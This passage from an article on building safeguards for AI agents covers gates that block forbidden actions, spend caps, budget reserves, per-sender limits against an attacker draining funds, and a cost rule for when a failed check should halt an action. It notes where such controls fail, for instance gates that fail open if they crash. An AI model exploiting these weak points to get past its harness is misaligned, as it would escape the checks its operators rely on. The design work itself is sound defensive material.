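GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test. Gates didn't help in a simulated shop whose tools already rejected forbidden changes. Success there fell from 40 of 64 runs to 37. That drop could be chance, although a faulty gate also blocked some valid retries. The researchers wrote and tested the gates on the same airline tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

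A gate can still leave an agent stuck. On one airline task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. These gates also fail open if they crash, which avoids false refusals in an experiment but would be a poor choice for real refunds.

An agent can still offer the customer something else after a gate blocks a cancellation, but it has no money left to look for an alternative once the spend cap blocks a call.

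### Leaving room to finish

The harness can set aside part of the budget for an orderly finish. For example, the hourly agent could start no new task once it has spent $19 and keep the last dollar for work in progress. That dollar pays for at least four more of the example calls, since each costs at most 24 cents. If an invoice correction starts at $18.90, the first call takes the total past $19, and the second uses the reserve.

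If a task needs another 20 calls, the reserve won't cover it, so the agent should use the reserve to reach a point where the work can safely wait. The harness should offer only the tools needed for that, or the agent may spend the reserve on something new. Saving the state, releasing the lock and alerting a person need no model calls, so the harness can do them even after spending reaches $20.

The agent can also slow down as it approaches the cap. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends slowing for sustained heavy use and hard cutoffs for individual runs that get out of control. It also recommends separate budgets for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day. If the hourly agent has spent $15 by noon, the remaining $5 pays for about six average runs. Running every hour would use up the money around 6 p.m., but running every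 two hours would make it last until midnight.

Slowing an agent down suits work that can wait. It doesn't make a looping agent less wasteful, but it gives people more time to notice the loop. A delay in the middle of a task could lengthen the gap between canceling an invoice and issuing its replacement, so the harness should apply the delay only between tasks.

Stopping only the affected part protects the rest of the work. For example, the harness could spend at most $2 a day on tasks from any one sender, so an attacker with one email address could use only a tenth of the budget. An attacker with ten addresses could still use all of it, unless the harness also reserves part of it for known customers.

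### Choosing what to do for each action

The best response to a failed check depends on what the agent is about to do. One way to compare the options is to estimate *p*, the chance that there is a real problem, *D*, the damage if the agent continues, and *S*, the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile on average when:

*p* × *D* > *S*

Suppose the harness can't confirm whether the agent has already paid a $500 bill, and there is a 2% chance that it has. The expected cost of paying twice is then $10, so the harness should stop if a delay would cost less than that. If the agent only wants to save a draft reply, a mistake might cost a few cents, and stopping for a weekend would cost more. These estimates will be rough, but for many actions the two costs differ so much that a rough estimate is enough.

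For the hourly agent, the rules might look like this:

| Action | If a required check can't run |
|---|---|
| Alert a person or save a copy of the records | Continue |
| Draft a reply for a person to review | Continue within a small fixed allowance |
| Finish a sequence that has already started | Continue from the reserve if the records of the earlier steps are sound |
| Pay a bill, email a customer or delete data | Refuse |

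The allowance and the reserve need their own counters. If the harness can't read them, it should not make any paid calls.

Whether someone can undo an action also depends on the circumstances. The harness should treat a deletion as permanent unless someone has tested restoring the data from a copy the agent can't delete, unlike Grigorev's automatic snapshots.
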